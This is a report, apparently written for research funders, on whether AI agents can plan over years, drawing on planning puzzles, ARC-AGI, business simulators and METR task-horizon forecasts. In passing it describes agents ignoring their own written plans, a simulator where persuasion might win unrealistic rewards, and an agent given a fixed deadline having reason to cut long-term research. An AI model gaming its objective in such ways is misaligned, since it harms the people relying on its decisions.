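Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, argues that language models can't plan reliably on their own but can help other programs plan. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), he and his colleagues propose that a model suggest plans for outside programs to check, and that those programs send back the errors. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models struggled to correct their own plans and gained little from writing out their reasoning.

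A program that checks research funding plans could reject one that overspends or opens a laboratory before its construction is finished. No program can check whether physics deserves more money than medicine, so Kambhampati's approach would catch mistakes in a plan's details but leave its main judgement untested.

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, proposed a system with a hierarchy of world models. The upper levels predict far ahead in little detail, and the lower levels predict the near future in more detail. The system plans at the top first, and each stage of that plan becomes a goal for the level below. For a research funder, the top level might plan to have a fusion industry by 2050, and the level below would work out how many engineers to train by 2035.

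This design is well suited to planning over decades because it combines macro-actions with state abstraction. But the upper levels would have to learn about distant results from the few, short records that national research systems provide.

The best evidence against the sceptics comes from formal planning puzzles. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave language models 360 new tasks of eight kinds, including stacking blocks and delivering packages. The models received the complete rules and could not use tools. A separate program checked every plan. The researchers also scrambled the names of all objects and actions to test whether the models relied on familiar words.

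| System | Tasks solved | Solved with names scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Some of the valid plans ran to several hundred steps, and one of GPT-5's had 1,729. Gemini identified four of the eight puzzles in its written reasoning despite the scrambled names, so it may have drawn on memorised information about those. On the other four, scrambling reduced the number of tasks it solved by only seven in total. It is no longer plausible that language models can't produce long, correct plans.

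Kambhampati's argument for plan checkers still partly holds. Gemini failed to produce a valid plan for 115 of the tasks, and a user without the checking program might not have known which ones. It fell furthest behind LAMA, an older conventional planner, on a resource-management puzzle called Rovers, where Gemini solved 16 of 45 tasks and LAMA solved 34.

For a funder, the greater limitation is that any valid plan counted as a success. Corrêa and colleagues say that conventional planners are still far better at finding the shortest plan. Almost any division of a research budget that adds up is valid in this sense, but a funder wants to know which is best.

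### What ARC-AGI scores show

Unlike someone solving the planning puzzles, a funder is never given the rules. The ARC-AGI tests, from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, measure whether a system can work out unfamiliar rules for itself. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the system sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harder version made up of turn-based games without instructions, all of which people can solve. The player has to explore, discover the goal and plan how to reach it.

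When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best AI model scored about 0.5 per cent. By late November, ARC Prize listed these results:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |

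The last two models are almost as good as the leaders at inferring a rule from the examples in ARC-AGI-1, but they fail nearly all of the games. Finding a pattern in information already laid out is apparently much easier than deciding what to try and acting on the result. Funders should therefore be careful about treating a model's skill at summarising research as evidence that it can plan research.

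ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how an earlier leading model solved the games. GPT-6 Astra invented a compact notation for each game to record the positions of objects and the planned order of moves. This is state abstraction, because the notes included what affected the next decision and left out the rest of the screen. Astra also needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96 per cent of levels, which matters for a funder, who gets few tries.

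The scores depend heavily on how the testing software handles a model's memory. Astra scored 62.7 per cent when the software let it carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9 per cent when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning and condensed long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent that helped with a research budget for years would also depend on what its software kept from earlier reviews.

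ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test the main difficulties of research funding. In its games, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, each game has a fixed goal, and the player sees the result of a move at once. ARC Prize says the games don't represent the complexity of the real world. A model can check its theory of a game by making another move, but a funder with a theory about doctoral students may wait ten years for evidence.

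### The same choice in a different form

A model may also recognize a trade-off in one form and miss it in another. *ALLOCBENCH* (Wang and Xu, 2026) tests this with a simple investment problem. Sixty items of eight types arrive one at a time, and the agent can claim up to three types. Claiming a type earns one point for the current item and one for each later item of that type. Three of the types are common and five are rare, but the agent isn't told which. A good strategy is to claim a type the second time it appears.

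Wang and Xu presented the same sequences in four forms. The simplest used coloured balls, and the second used mathematics problems that the agent could claim without solving. The third also required the agent to write code for each type it claimed, although the code didn't affect its score. The fourth required working, reusable scripts. The table shows how many of each model's claims came the first time it saw a type, so lower figures mean more patience.

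| Form of the task | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured balls | 28% | 4% | 15% | 24% |
| Mathematics problems | 33% | 0% | 29% | 0% |
| Code required | 99% | 92% | 85% | 39% |
| Working scripts required | 100% | 99% | 88% | 100% |

All four models waited when the items were balls but rushed when they had to build working scripts. Opus wrote about gathering information before committing in the ball task, but with scripts it started on the immediate problem and didn't mention the budget until it had almost run out.

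Wang and Xu also trained a smaller model, Qwen, to wait. Its share of hasty claims about the balls fell from 74 per cent to 6, and it still waited when coins or arrows replaced the balls. The training had no measurable effect on its patience with the mathematics problems. Wang and Xu suspect that developers train models on unrelated coding problems, where a tool built for one problem is never useful for the next, but they haven't tested this explanation.

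The experiment probably exaggerates how unwise the models' choices were. Wang and Xu made sure that a rare type appeared among the first three items, and on these sequences waiting earned an average of 43.0 points, compared with 34.6 for claiming at first sight. They calculated that an agent that knew only that there were eight types would earn almost the same either way, 37.0 points by waiting and 36.7 by claiming at first sight. They also had to run both GPT models with extended reasoning switched off. The change in behaviour between forms is still striking, because the best strategy was the same in all four.

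Research funders face this kind of choice when they decide whether to build something that many later projects could use, such as a patient database or an imaging centre. An agent drafting the business case for a centre might commit to it too readily, even if it would have advised waiting when asked only about the budget. Wang and Xu suggest having one agent decide what to build and another build it. A funder could also put the same decision to an agent twice, once as a plain budget question and once as part of a drafting job, and look into any differences between the answers.

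## How do AI agents fare over simulated years?

Researchers can test how an AI agent handles a budget over many years by putting it in charge of a simulated organisation, where years pass in hours. Four tests from 2026 come closest to long-term budgeting. In each, a language model agent manages limited money through a long series of linked decisions without seeing some of the facts that matter. In the main version of one test, every model reached the end of twenty simulated years. In another test, about half the attempts went bankrupt within 500 days.

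### Twenty years in charge of a football club

*FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) had 15 language models each run a simulated football club for 20 years. The agent buys and sells players, negotiates contracts, picks the team, and invests in facilities and young players. The simulator pauses 340 to 400 times per run for the agent to make decisions, and the club's board can fire the agent for poor results or overspending.

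Some of this resembles research funding. The agent never learns a player's true ability and has to rely on scouts, each with a permanent bias. Facilities and young players cost money immediately but bring benefits years later. Each pause starts a new conversation, in which the agent can look up past results but remembers its plans only if it wrote them in a notebook.

For a club that has gained value, the final score is

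18 ln(1 + H/60) + 10 ln(1 + V/40) + 6 ln(1 + M/80)

where ln is the natural logarithm. H counts honours, with 100 points for a league title and 20 for a top-four finish. V is the club's gain in value after inflation and M is the value of its players, both in millions of credits. Because of the logarithms, each further success adds less. One title is worth about 18 points and ten titles about 52.

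Wang and colleagues ran each model in three different simulated leagues. The table shows some of the average scores.

| Manager | Score |
|---|---|
| Script that can read the hidden facts | 95.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 (best model) | 90.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 88.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.4 |
| Best of six human beginners (one run) | 74.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (worst model) | 36.9 |
| Script that follows sensible fixed rules | 17.1 |
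| Script that does nothing | −0.9 |

Claude Fable 5 scored close to a script that was given every player's true ability and every seller's lowest price. The script's decisions aren't perfect, and Wang and colleagues put a loose upper limit of about 145 on the score.

All 15 models reached year 20 in all three leagues, but a manager who was fired or ran out of money could return up to three times, with a score penalty. The board fired one small model in all three leagues, and it still reached year 20 each time.

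The human players did worse than most of the models. None of the six had played before, so their results are weak evidence of how an experienced manager would do. Four lost their jobs so often that their runs ended early. The best took ten hours and finished level with the model in 13th place. The human players also ran into the credit assignment problem. One kept losing with their strongest team, then won with a weaker one after injuries and couldn't tell why. But one worked out a rule that appeared in no model's output, which was to sign every contract for the maximum five years because the team's players improve and wages rise.

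Early results were a poor guide to later ones. In one of the three leagues, the correlation between the models' ranking after five years and their final ranking was 0.19, where 1 would mean the same order. For the ranking after 15 years, the correlation with the final ranking was 0.78. DeepSeek V4 Pro led after both five and ten years but finished 12th.

### Habits that went with high scores

The behavior most closely linked to a high score was cutting investments that were slow to pay off near the end of the simulation. In the last four years, Claude Fable 5 reduced its investments in facilities and young players from 2.4 to 0.8 a season, while Gemini 3.5 Flash increased them from 2.4 to 3.3 and was still building in year 19. Across the 15 models, a late rise in these investments correlated with a lower final score (−0.58). Leaving cash idle also correlated with lower scores (−0.50), and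 starting contract renewals early correlated with higher ones (+0.45). Models that generated more text while working did no better.

Each of these correlations had the same sign in all three leagues, which makes them somewhat more credible. But with only 15 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.52 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and only the first one does.

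An agent that tends to cut slow investments would also serve a national funder badly. The football test ends after year 20, so an agent gains little from a young player who would mature in year 23. British research will continue after 2056, but an agent told to maximise benefits by that year would have good reason to stop funding basic research in the 2040s, unless the funder also gave it credit for the laboratories and trained people it left behind.

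The models learned little about prices. The script with access to the hidden facts buys each player with a single offer, because it knows the lowest price the seller will take. The typical model made 30 offers for every completed purchase, the best made nine and the worst made 73. The difficulty is partly deliberate, since each rejected bid raises the seller's price, but the models went through hundreds of rejections without working out the sellers' lowest prices. A research funder learns even less from the applications it rejects than the models could learn from rejected bids.

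Wang and colleagues also describe two opposite mistakes in how agents kept their notebooks. GPT-5.6 Sol kept adding entries and rarely removed any, so its current plans were hard to find among the old ones. Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.7 Max rewrote almost everything each season, so they never kept a plan long enough to carry it out. Claude Fable 5 avoided both mistakes by keeping a stable outline and updating the details. This account of good planning is plausible, but the scores support it only weakly. GPT-5.6 Sol still finished fourth, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which changed its notebook at about the typical rate, came last.

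Good written plans did not always lead to good decisions either. In a second version of the test, all 15 models competed in the same league. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote in year 10 that it should spend its idle cash on better players, and wrote a similar note in year 19, but it finished with about 2,100 million credits unspent.

Competition also changed the ranking. Claude Fable 5 won again, but Kimi K2.6 fell from second to ninth and DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from ninth to third. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash used up their restarts and never reached year 20. The researchers ran this league only once, so some of those changes may be due to luck.

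### Running a start-up

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts an agent in charge of a fictional software company with $1 million and no customers. For 500 simulated days, the agent sets prices, buys advertising, funds product development and negotiates with large clients. The run ends if the company's cash falls below zero. Most spending reduces cash immediately but brings in revenue or improves the product only weeks later. The agent has to infer customer satisfaction from cancellations and complaints, while competitors improve and the economy changes.

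Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each, and 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. In their best runs, Claude Fable 5 finished with $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million. No other model ended a run with more than the $1 million it started with. Three models never went bankrupt but lost most of their money.

A fixed rule that used no language model earned $15.8 million, more than any of the agents. It kept prices steady, concentrated advertising and development on a few groups of customers, and adjusted computing capacity to recent use. The comparison favours the rule, because Chen and colleagues tried a range of settings for it and reported the best one, while an agent had to find its strategy as it ran the company.

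The researchers then shortened the simulation to 50 days, and every model they evaluated still lost money. A shorter run leaves less time for investments to pay off, but it also removes most of the long-term planning, so length can't be the only problem. When Chen and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 without the competitor, the task became much easier.

The models did far better in an earlier set of results. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reported best runs of $47.2 million for Claude Fable 5, $27.8 million for Claude Opus 4.8 and $21.3 million for GPT-5.5, all above the result of the same fixed rule. GPT-5.5 also made a profit in the 50-day test. In the revised results, its best full run ends with $33,000. The earlier results suggested that the best AI models beat the simple rule, but the revised results support the opposite conclusion.

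### Keeping a lender solvent for eleven years

In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, Han, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested agents on work closer to a finance ministry's. In their simulator, EnterpriseArena, an agent is finance chief of a consumer lender. It has $15 million and must keep the company solvent for 132 months. Each month it can do only one of three things: close the books to get accurate accounts, ask investors or lenders for money, or wait. New money takes one to six months to arrive.

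The company survived in only 16 per cent of the runs. Most of the failures came between months 40 and 60, when the simulated economy got worse. Two experienced finance professionals took the same test, and both kept the company alive, with an average final score of $152 million. They had built up a large reserve during the good years. The best model, Qwen3.5-9B, kept the company alive in four runs out of five and averaged $79 million. Another model from the same family, with more than forty times as many parameters, did so in one run out of five.

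The professionals closed the books in 94 per cent of months, while GPT-5.4 did nothing in 99 per cent of them. It checked the company's position at the start and then relied on increasingly old information until the money ran out. The larger Qwen model made repeated forecasts but never closed the books, so it based them on an optimistic picture that it had never checked.

The economy follows the same path in every run, so the test shows how agents cope with one particular downturn. How people compare with the models also depends on their experience. Finance professionals scored almost twice as much as the best model on this test, while beginners lost to most of the models at football. Civil servants who have spent years on research budgets are more like the finance professionals than the beginners.

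### Clients that can't be trusted

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) covers a single simulated year. The agent runs a start-up with $200,000 and eight employees, and earns money by accepting jobs from six clients. About a third of clients offer attractive fees, but once the agent has accepted a job from them, the amount of work at least triples and the agent almost always misses the deadline. The agent can discover this only by noticing a pattern in its failures, and it can no longer see anything more than 20 turns old except what it has written on a notepad.

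He and colleagues tested 12 models three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $1.27 million on average, GLM-5 with $1.21 million and GPT-5.4 with just over $1 million. Seven models ended with less than they had started with. Notepad use was the strongest predictor of success. The best models listed clients to avoid, but two thirds of all runs contained no such list.

Some agents did not follow their own notes. On its seventh turn in one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a correct formula for checking whether it could finish a job in time, and a rule to take one job at a time. On its next turn it accepted four jobs without checking any of them, and over the run it averaged seven jobs at once. Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model, did something similar in a different company's simulator when it left its football money unspent.

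YC-Bench builds on Vending-Bench, a 2025 test by Backlund and Petersson in which an agent runs a vending machine. In the YC-Bench paper, He and colleagues point out that a badly chosen price in Vending-Bench affects the next day's sales, so the agent gets quick feedback. Chen and colleagues object that another language model plays the suppliers and may reward an agent for making unrealistic promises. The newer tests calculate results mostly or entirely from fixed equations, which an agent can't change through persuasion.

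### Why an agent survives one test and fails another

| Test | Simulated time | Models | Runs per model | Runs that survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FM-Bench (one model per league) | 20 years | 15 | 3 | All, with restarts allowed |
| EnterpriseArena | 11 years | 11 | 5 | 16% |
| CEO-Bench | 500 days | 16 | 3 | 48% |
| YC-Bench | 1 year | 12 | 3 | 61% |

The longest simulation has the highest survival rate. Differences in which models were tested in the four simulations don't explain this pattern. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached year 20 in all three football leagues where it was the only model, but it went bankrupt in two of three CEO-Bench runs and failed four times out of five in EnterpriseArena.

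A better explanation is how forgiving each simulator is. A football club has a stadium and an income from the first day, so an agent that ignores an offer loses little and can recover even from a disaster. A start-up with no customers loses money until it finds some, and a single day with a negative balance ends the run. If that explanation is right, national research funding is closer to football, because a government doesn't go bankrupt over a few poor grants. But some research decisions, such as closing a laboratory or leaving an international project, are much harder to recover from.

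The simple rules also differ in quality. Every model beat the fixed rules at football, which were a single script for careful management written by a researcher. None beat the fixed rule in CEO-Bench, which was the best one found in a search. A comparison between AI and a simple rule means little unless the reader knows how much work went into the rule.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of length more directly in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*. They lengthened tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots by adding subtasks. Success held up fairly well at first and then dropped sharply. The drop came after very few additions in web tasks and later in database tasks.

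The plateau followed by a sharp drop suggests that mistakes became more likely as the tasks grew, although the added subtasks were not all the same size. If an agent had the same independent chance q of getting each step right, it would complete n steps with probability qⁿ, and its success rate would fall most at the first step. At 90 per cent per step, for example, it would complete two steps 81 per cent of the time and three steps 73 per cent.

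Wang, Bai and colleagues sorted the failures into seven types. About 72 per cent involved mistakes made during the work, such as misreading instructions, planning steps badly or building on an earlier error. The rest came from false assumptions, lost information, and the agent no longer following instructions that were still in view. In one example, an agent shopping for a new product set the right filter, clicked through many pages and then added a refurbished one to the basket.

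A language model sorted most of these failures, and the researchers compared its sorting with a person's on only 40 of them. The agents also used models from 2025. Even so, the same kinds of mistake appear in the business simulations, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 forgot its rule and the larger Qwen model relied on assumptions it had never checked.

### The surrounding software and the number of runs

As with ARC-AGI-3, an agent's results depend partly on the software around the model. Chen and colleagues normally used a simple program that cleared the agent's history every week but kept a file of its own notes. When they ran Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, two popular programs for writing software, both models took fewer actions per simulated day and earned less. The researchers suspect that these programs' built-in instructions suit coding better than management.

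More memory doesn't always help. He et al. let four models keep between 20 and 50 turns of conversation. GPT-5.4 Mini's average final funds more than doubled when it kept 30 turns instead of 20, but fell when it kept more. GPT-5.4 did best with 20 turns.

The small number of runs is a more serious weakness. GPT-5.6 Sol's $11.3 million in CEO-Bench was the best of its three runs, and the other two ended in bankruptcy around day 190. If those two count as zero, its average is $3.8 million, which is a better guide than the best run for a funder that gets only one attempt.

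Luck can also make a model look reliable. If all 16 models in CEO-Bench had an even chance of bankruptcy in each run, about two would survive all three runs, and three actually did. In the football test, Claude Fable 5's average lead over Kimi K2.6 was 2.5 points, while the standard deviation of its own scores was 5.2. EnterpriseArena reports averages over five runs, but it gives Gemini 3.1 Pro a survival rate of 50 per cent, which is impossible with five runs.

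Newer models have since replaced many of those tested. GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, which solve nearly all of the ARC-AGI-3 games, may well manage a simulated company better.

### What carries over to a research budget

Agents in the simulators make many decisions and see the results quickly, while research funding involves few decisions and long delays. A product development project in CEO-Bench takes days or weeks, so an agent can see the results of one and start another many times in 500 days. A football manager makes hundreds of decisions in 20 years, while a government sets only seven or eight research budgets in 30.

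An agent or its developers can also repeat a simulation. The football simulator can play through 20 years in 76 seconds on one processor, excluding the agent's thinking time, and Claude Opus 4.6 took about 70 minutes to complete a year of YC-Bench. The equations stay the same throughout, and the simulated economy changes only in ways the designers wrote in advance. The designers didn't have to allow for a government abolishing the department that runs the budget.

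Every simulator also has a score that determines which manager did best. Wang, Gao and colleagues chose the 18, 10 and 6 in the football score by adjusting them until the formula ranked four scripts in a sensible order, with the one that decides at random last and the one that reads hidden facts first. Nobody could check a formula for the value of research in that way, because there is no set of national budgets whose correct order is already known.

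High scores are therefore weak evidence that an agent could plan research funding. Han and colleagues warn against reading them as a sign that agents are ready for real financial work, and Wang, Gao and colleagues say nobody has tested whether their ranking holds in other settings. Low scores are more informative for a funder. If an agent stops checking the accounts or breaks its own rules when feedback comes within weeks, there is little reason to expect it to behave better when feedback takes decades, and its mistakes would be much harder to notice. An agent in charge of research funding might stop looking for new evidence and still produce reasonable-looking budgets for years.

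A funder could at least make the same comparison with a simple rule. Before trusting an agent's changes to the budget, officials could ask what it expects to gain over keeping every field's share the same, and record the answer. They could also build a simulator in which most results arrive after the last of eight budget reviews. This would show whether the agent keeps its accounts up to date, follows its written plan and explains any departure from it. They still couldn't test whether the agent backs the right science, because the simulator's builders would have to invent the link between grants and discoveries.

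## When might AI handle tasks that last years?

Many forecasters predict when powerful AI will arrive from the length of the tasks AI can do. They define "length" in different ways, but none of the usual measures includes the wait between a grant and its results. A system that could do twenty years of work by one of these measures might therefore be unable to plan twenty years of research.

### From training length to task length

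Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) asked when developers could afford enough computing power to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Her answer depended heavily on what she called the effective horizon length. This is how much experience a model must go through, on average, before its developers can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. (The effective horizon in reinforcement learning, which the discount factor sets, is a different quantity.) In simplified form, the computing power needed for training is

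computation per second of experience × seconds per training example × number of examples

The middle term is the horizon length, which is how much experience the model needs for each training example. The computing power needed for training rises in proportion to it. A model learning to predict the next word gets immediate feedback, while one learning to run a company from whether the company survives the year needs a year of experience per example. Cotra considered lengths from one second to about thirty years. If the computing power that developers can afford doubled every year, moving from an hour per example to a year would delay the result by about 13 years.

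Cotra's central estimate was around 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because short training examples had begun to look sufficient. Events since then have mostly supported that change. Developers train language models to predict words and then to complete tasks lasting minutes or hours, and the resulting agents can do some work that takes a person days. This is good evidence that long software projects don't require year-long training examples, but much weaker evidence about work that nobody can assess for decades. Cotra now works at METR, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes her saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year".

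In *Clarifying and Predicting AGI* (2023), Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed a scale based on how long experts have for a task rather than on training. A system is a one-hour AGI (artificial general intelligence) if it beats most experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have an hour for each. The scale runs from one second to one year and beyond. Ngo thought the best systems of 2023 were close to one-minute AGI and a couple of years away from one-hour AGI.

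For software alone, that was about right or slightly cautious, since the best model of August 2025 could complete about half of tasks that were about three hours long. But Ngo's definition is much stricter because it covers most cognitive tasks and requires the system to beat experts. AI progress has been too uneven for a single point on his scale to describe it well.

### How METR measures a task horizon

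METR turned a similar idea into a measurement. It pays skilled people to complete software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the researchers fit a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

P(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

P(t) is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50 per cent task horizon, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and β is 1, the agent would have an 80 per cent chance of completing a four-hour task and less than a 1 per cent chance of completing one that takes a working year of 2,000 hours.

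The horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent runs, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. The people in the comparison start each task without background knowledge, like new employees. A job that splits easily into separate pieces doesn't count as long, so METR would treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Scoring 1,000 grant applications is also a short task by that rule.

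The horizons have grown very quickly. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the first four figures below.

| Model | Date | 50% task horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

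The recent figures are very uncertain. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the test, leaving little evidence of its limit. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements of public models with a new set of tasks, including some that take people far longer and some that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on judgement than on coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.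 A research funder's job is more like choosing what is worth testing than repairing a program.

### Extending the line to twenty working years

A simple extrapolation starts from the 16-hour tasks AI could handle in March 2026 and counts how many times that length must double. One working year (2,000 hours) is 125 times as long, or about 7 doublings away. Twenty working years (40,000 hours) are about 11.3 doublings away. The dates depend on the doubling time. METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. Several later estimates are close to four months.

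| Doubling time | One working year | Twenty working years |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 20 months (November 2027) | 33 months (December 2028) |
| 4 months | 28 months (July 2028) | 45 months (December 2029) |
| 196 days | 45 months (December 2029) | 73 months (April 2032) |

This table is arithmetic, not a forecast. The starting value alone could move the dates considerably, because the two ends of METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 are 3.7 doublings apart, which is 15 months at a four-month doubling time. The table also assumes that every doubling is equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.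 Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, which gives some support for using doublings, but nobody has checked this for tasks that take a year.

Even a perfect extrapolation of AI time horizons wouldn't let us predict when AI could plan research over decades, because these horizons measure hours of work and exclude time spent waiting for results. An official can choose between funding a screening trial and an imaging centre in an afternoon, and the best agents can already handle tasks of that length. But an agent with a horizon of 40,000 hours would still have to wait as long as the official to learn whether the choice was right.

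METR's main tasks also have clear goals that a computer can check. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin stresses further differences from real work, most of which METR has also listed. The tasks involve no other agents to negotiate or compete with, few require careful use of limited resources, and few have severe consequences for a mistake. Setting a research budget involves all three. Witkin concludes that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, since the horizons track a large improvement in finishing long technical jobs. But his list is a fair summary of what a funder would still have to test.

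A 50 per cent success rate is also a low standard for decisions that a government makes so rarely. And timing how long people take becomes impractical as tasks get longer. METR can pay someone to work for two days, but researchers would have to estimate the length of a twenty-year task.

### What happens on real work

AI companies have begun to publish how often agents succeed at their own researchers' tasks. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed 23 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in March and 46 per cent in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models.

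These rates are well below what we would expect from METR's horizons. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that the 80 per cent horizon on real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for badly specified tasks, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's test are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR times people it hires, and an expert who knows a project may finish up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave the METR-based estimates three or four times as long as Naam's.

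Naam also argues that real-world horizons are growing much more slowly than forecasters expected. OpenAI's figures are mixed. A rough fit of METR's curve to the two pairs of success rates gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling about every five months. The 80 per cent horizon hardly grew, from 13 minutes to 16. Two points are very few for fitting a curve, and the 80 per cent figures lie outside the range of the data, but the same results can support claims of both rapid and slow progress. Agents succeed at long tasks much more often than they did, yet may still fail at a good number of short ones. Failures on short tasks would matter more to a funder, because someone has to check all the work if nobody knows which fifth of it is wrong.

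AI agents can also struggle to turn extra money into extra research. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, with up to $10,000 to spend on each run. People needed about $2,500 for each 1 per cent improvement. Each model gave better value than people only up to a certain budget, which ranged from $0 to $3,300, and two of the models made no real progress. Newer models may do better.

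### What current forecasts assume

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, expects the fastest progress. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast in November that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. The term means roughly the point at which an AI company would rather keep its AI researchers than have the best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

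The group no longer relies mainly on task horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explained in August that nobody knows what horizon would be long enough to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the required 80 per cent horizon from three years to one because a new model had impressed him.

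Their preferred method starts from how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated a twofold speed-up in August 2026 and assumed that it has to reach 20-fold, with the amount above 1 doubling every five months. Growing that amount from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. Much of the evidence for the doubling time comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff, who may overestimate how much AI helps them.

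The group brought its dates forward in November mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that AI progress there was about twice as fast as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, and that METR credited AI with most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check that judgement. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration.

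The AI Futures Project's most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large AI-driven speed-up by November at less than 4 per cent. Its forecasters conclude that their model was wrong, but METR's estimate could also be too high. The forecasters' record suggests some caution, since Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found progress at about 65 per cent of the pace in their earlier scenario. They later raised that figure to about 75 per cent. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, takes the METR findings seriously but still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent.

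Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* (2026) makes the more modest claim that at some point in 2027 AI could handle tasks that take a person weeks, assuming the trend in METR's horizons continues. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written a series on AI and computing power, instead expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He thinks developers got quick gains by expanding reinforcement learning from a small share of their training costs, and can't keep doing that once it is a large share.

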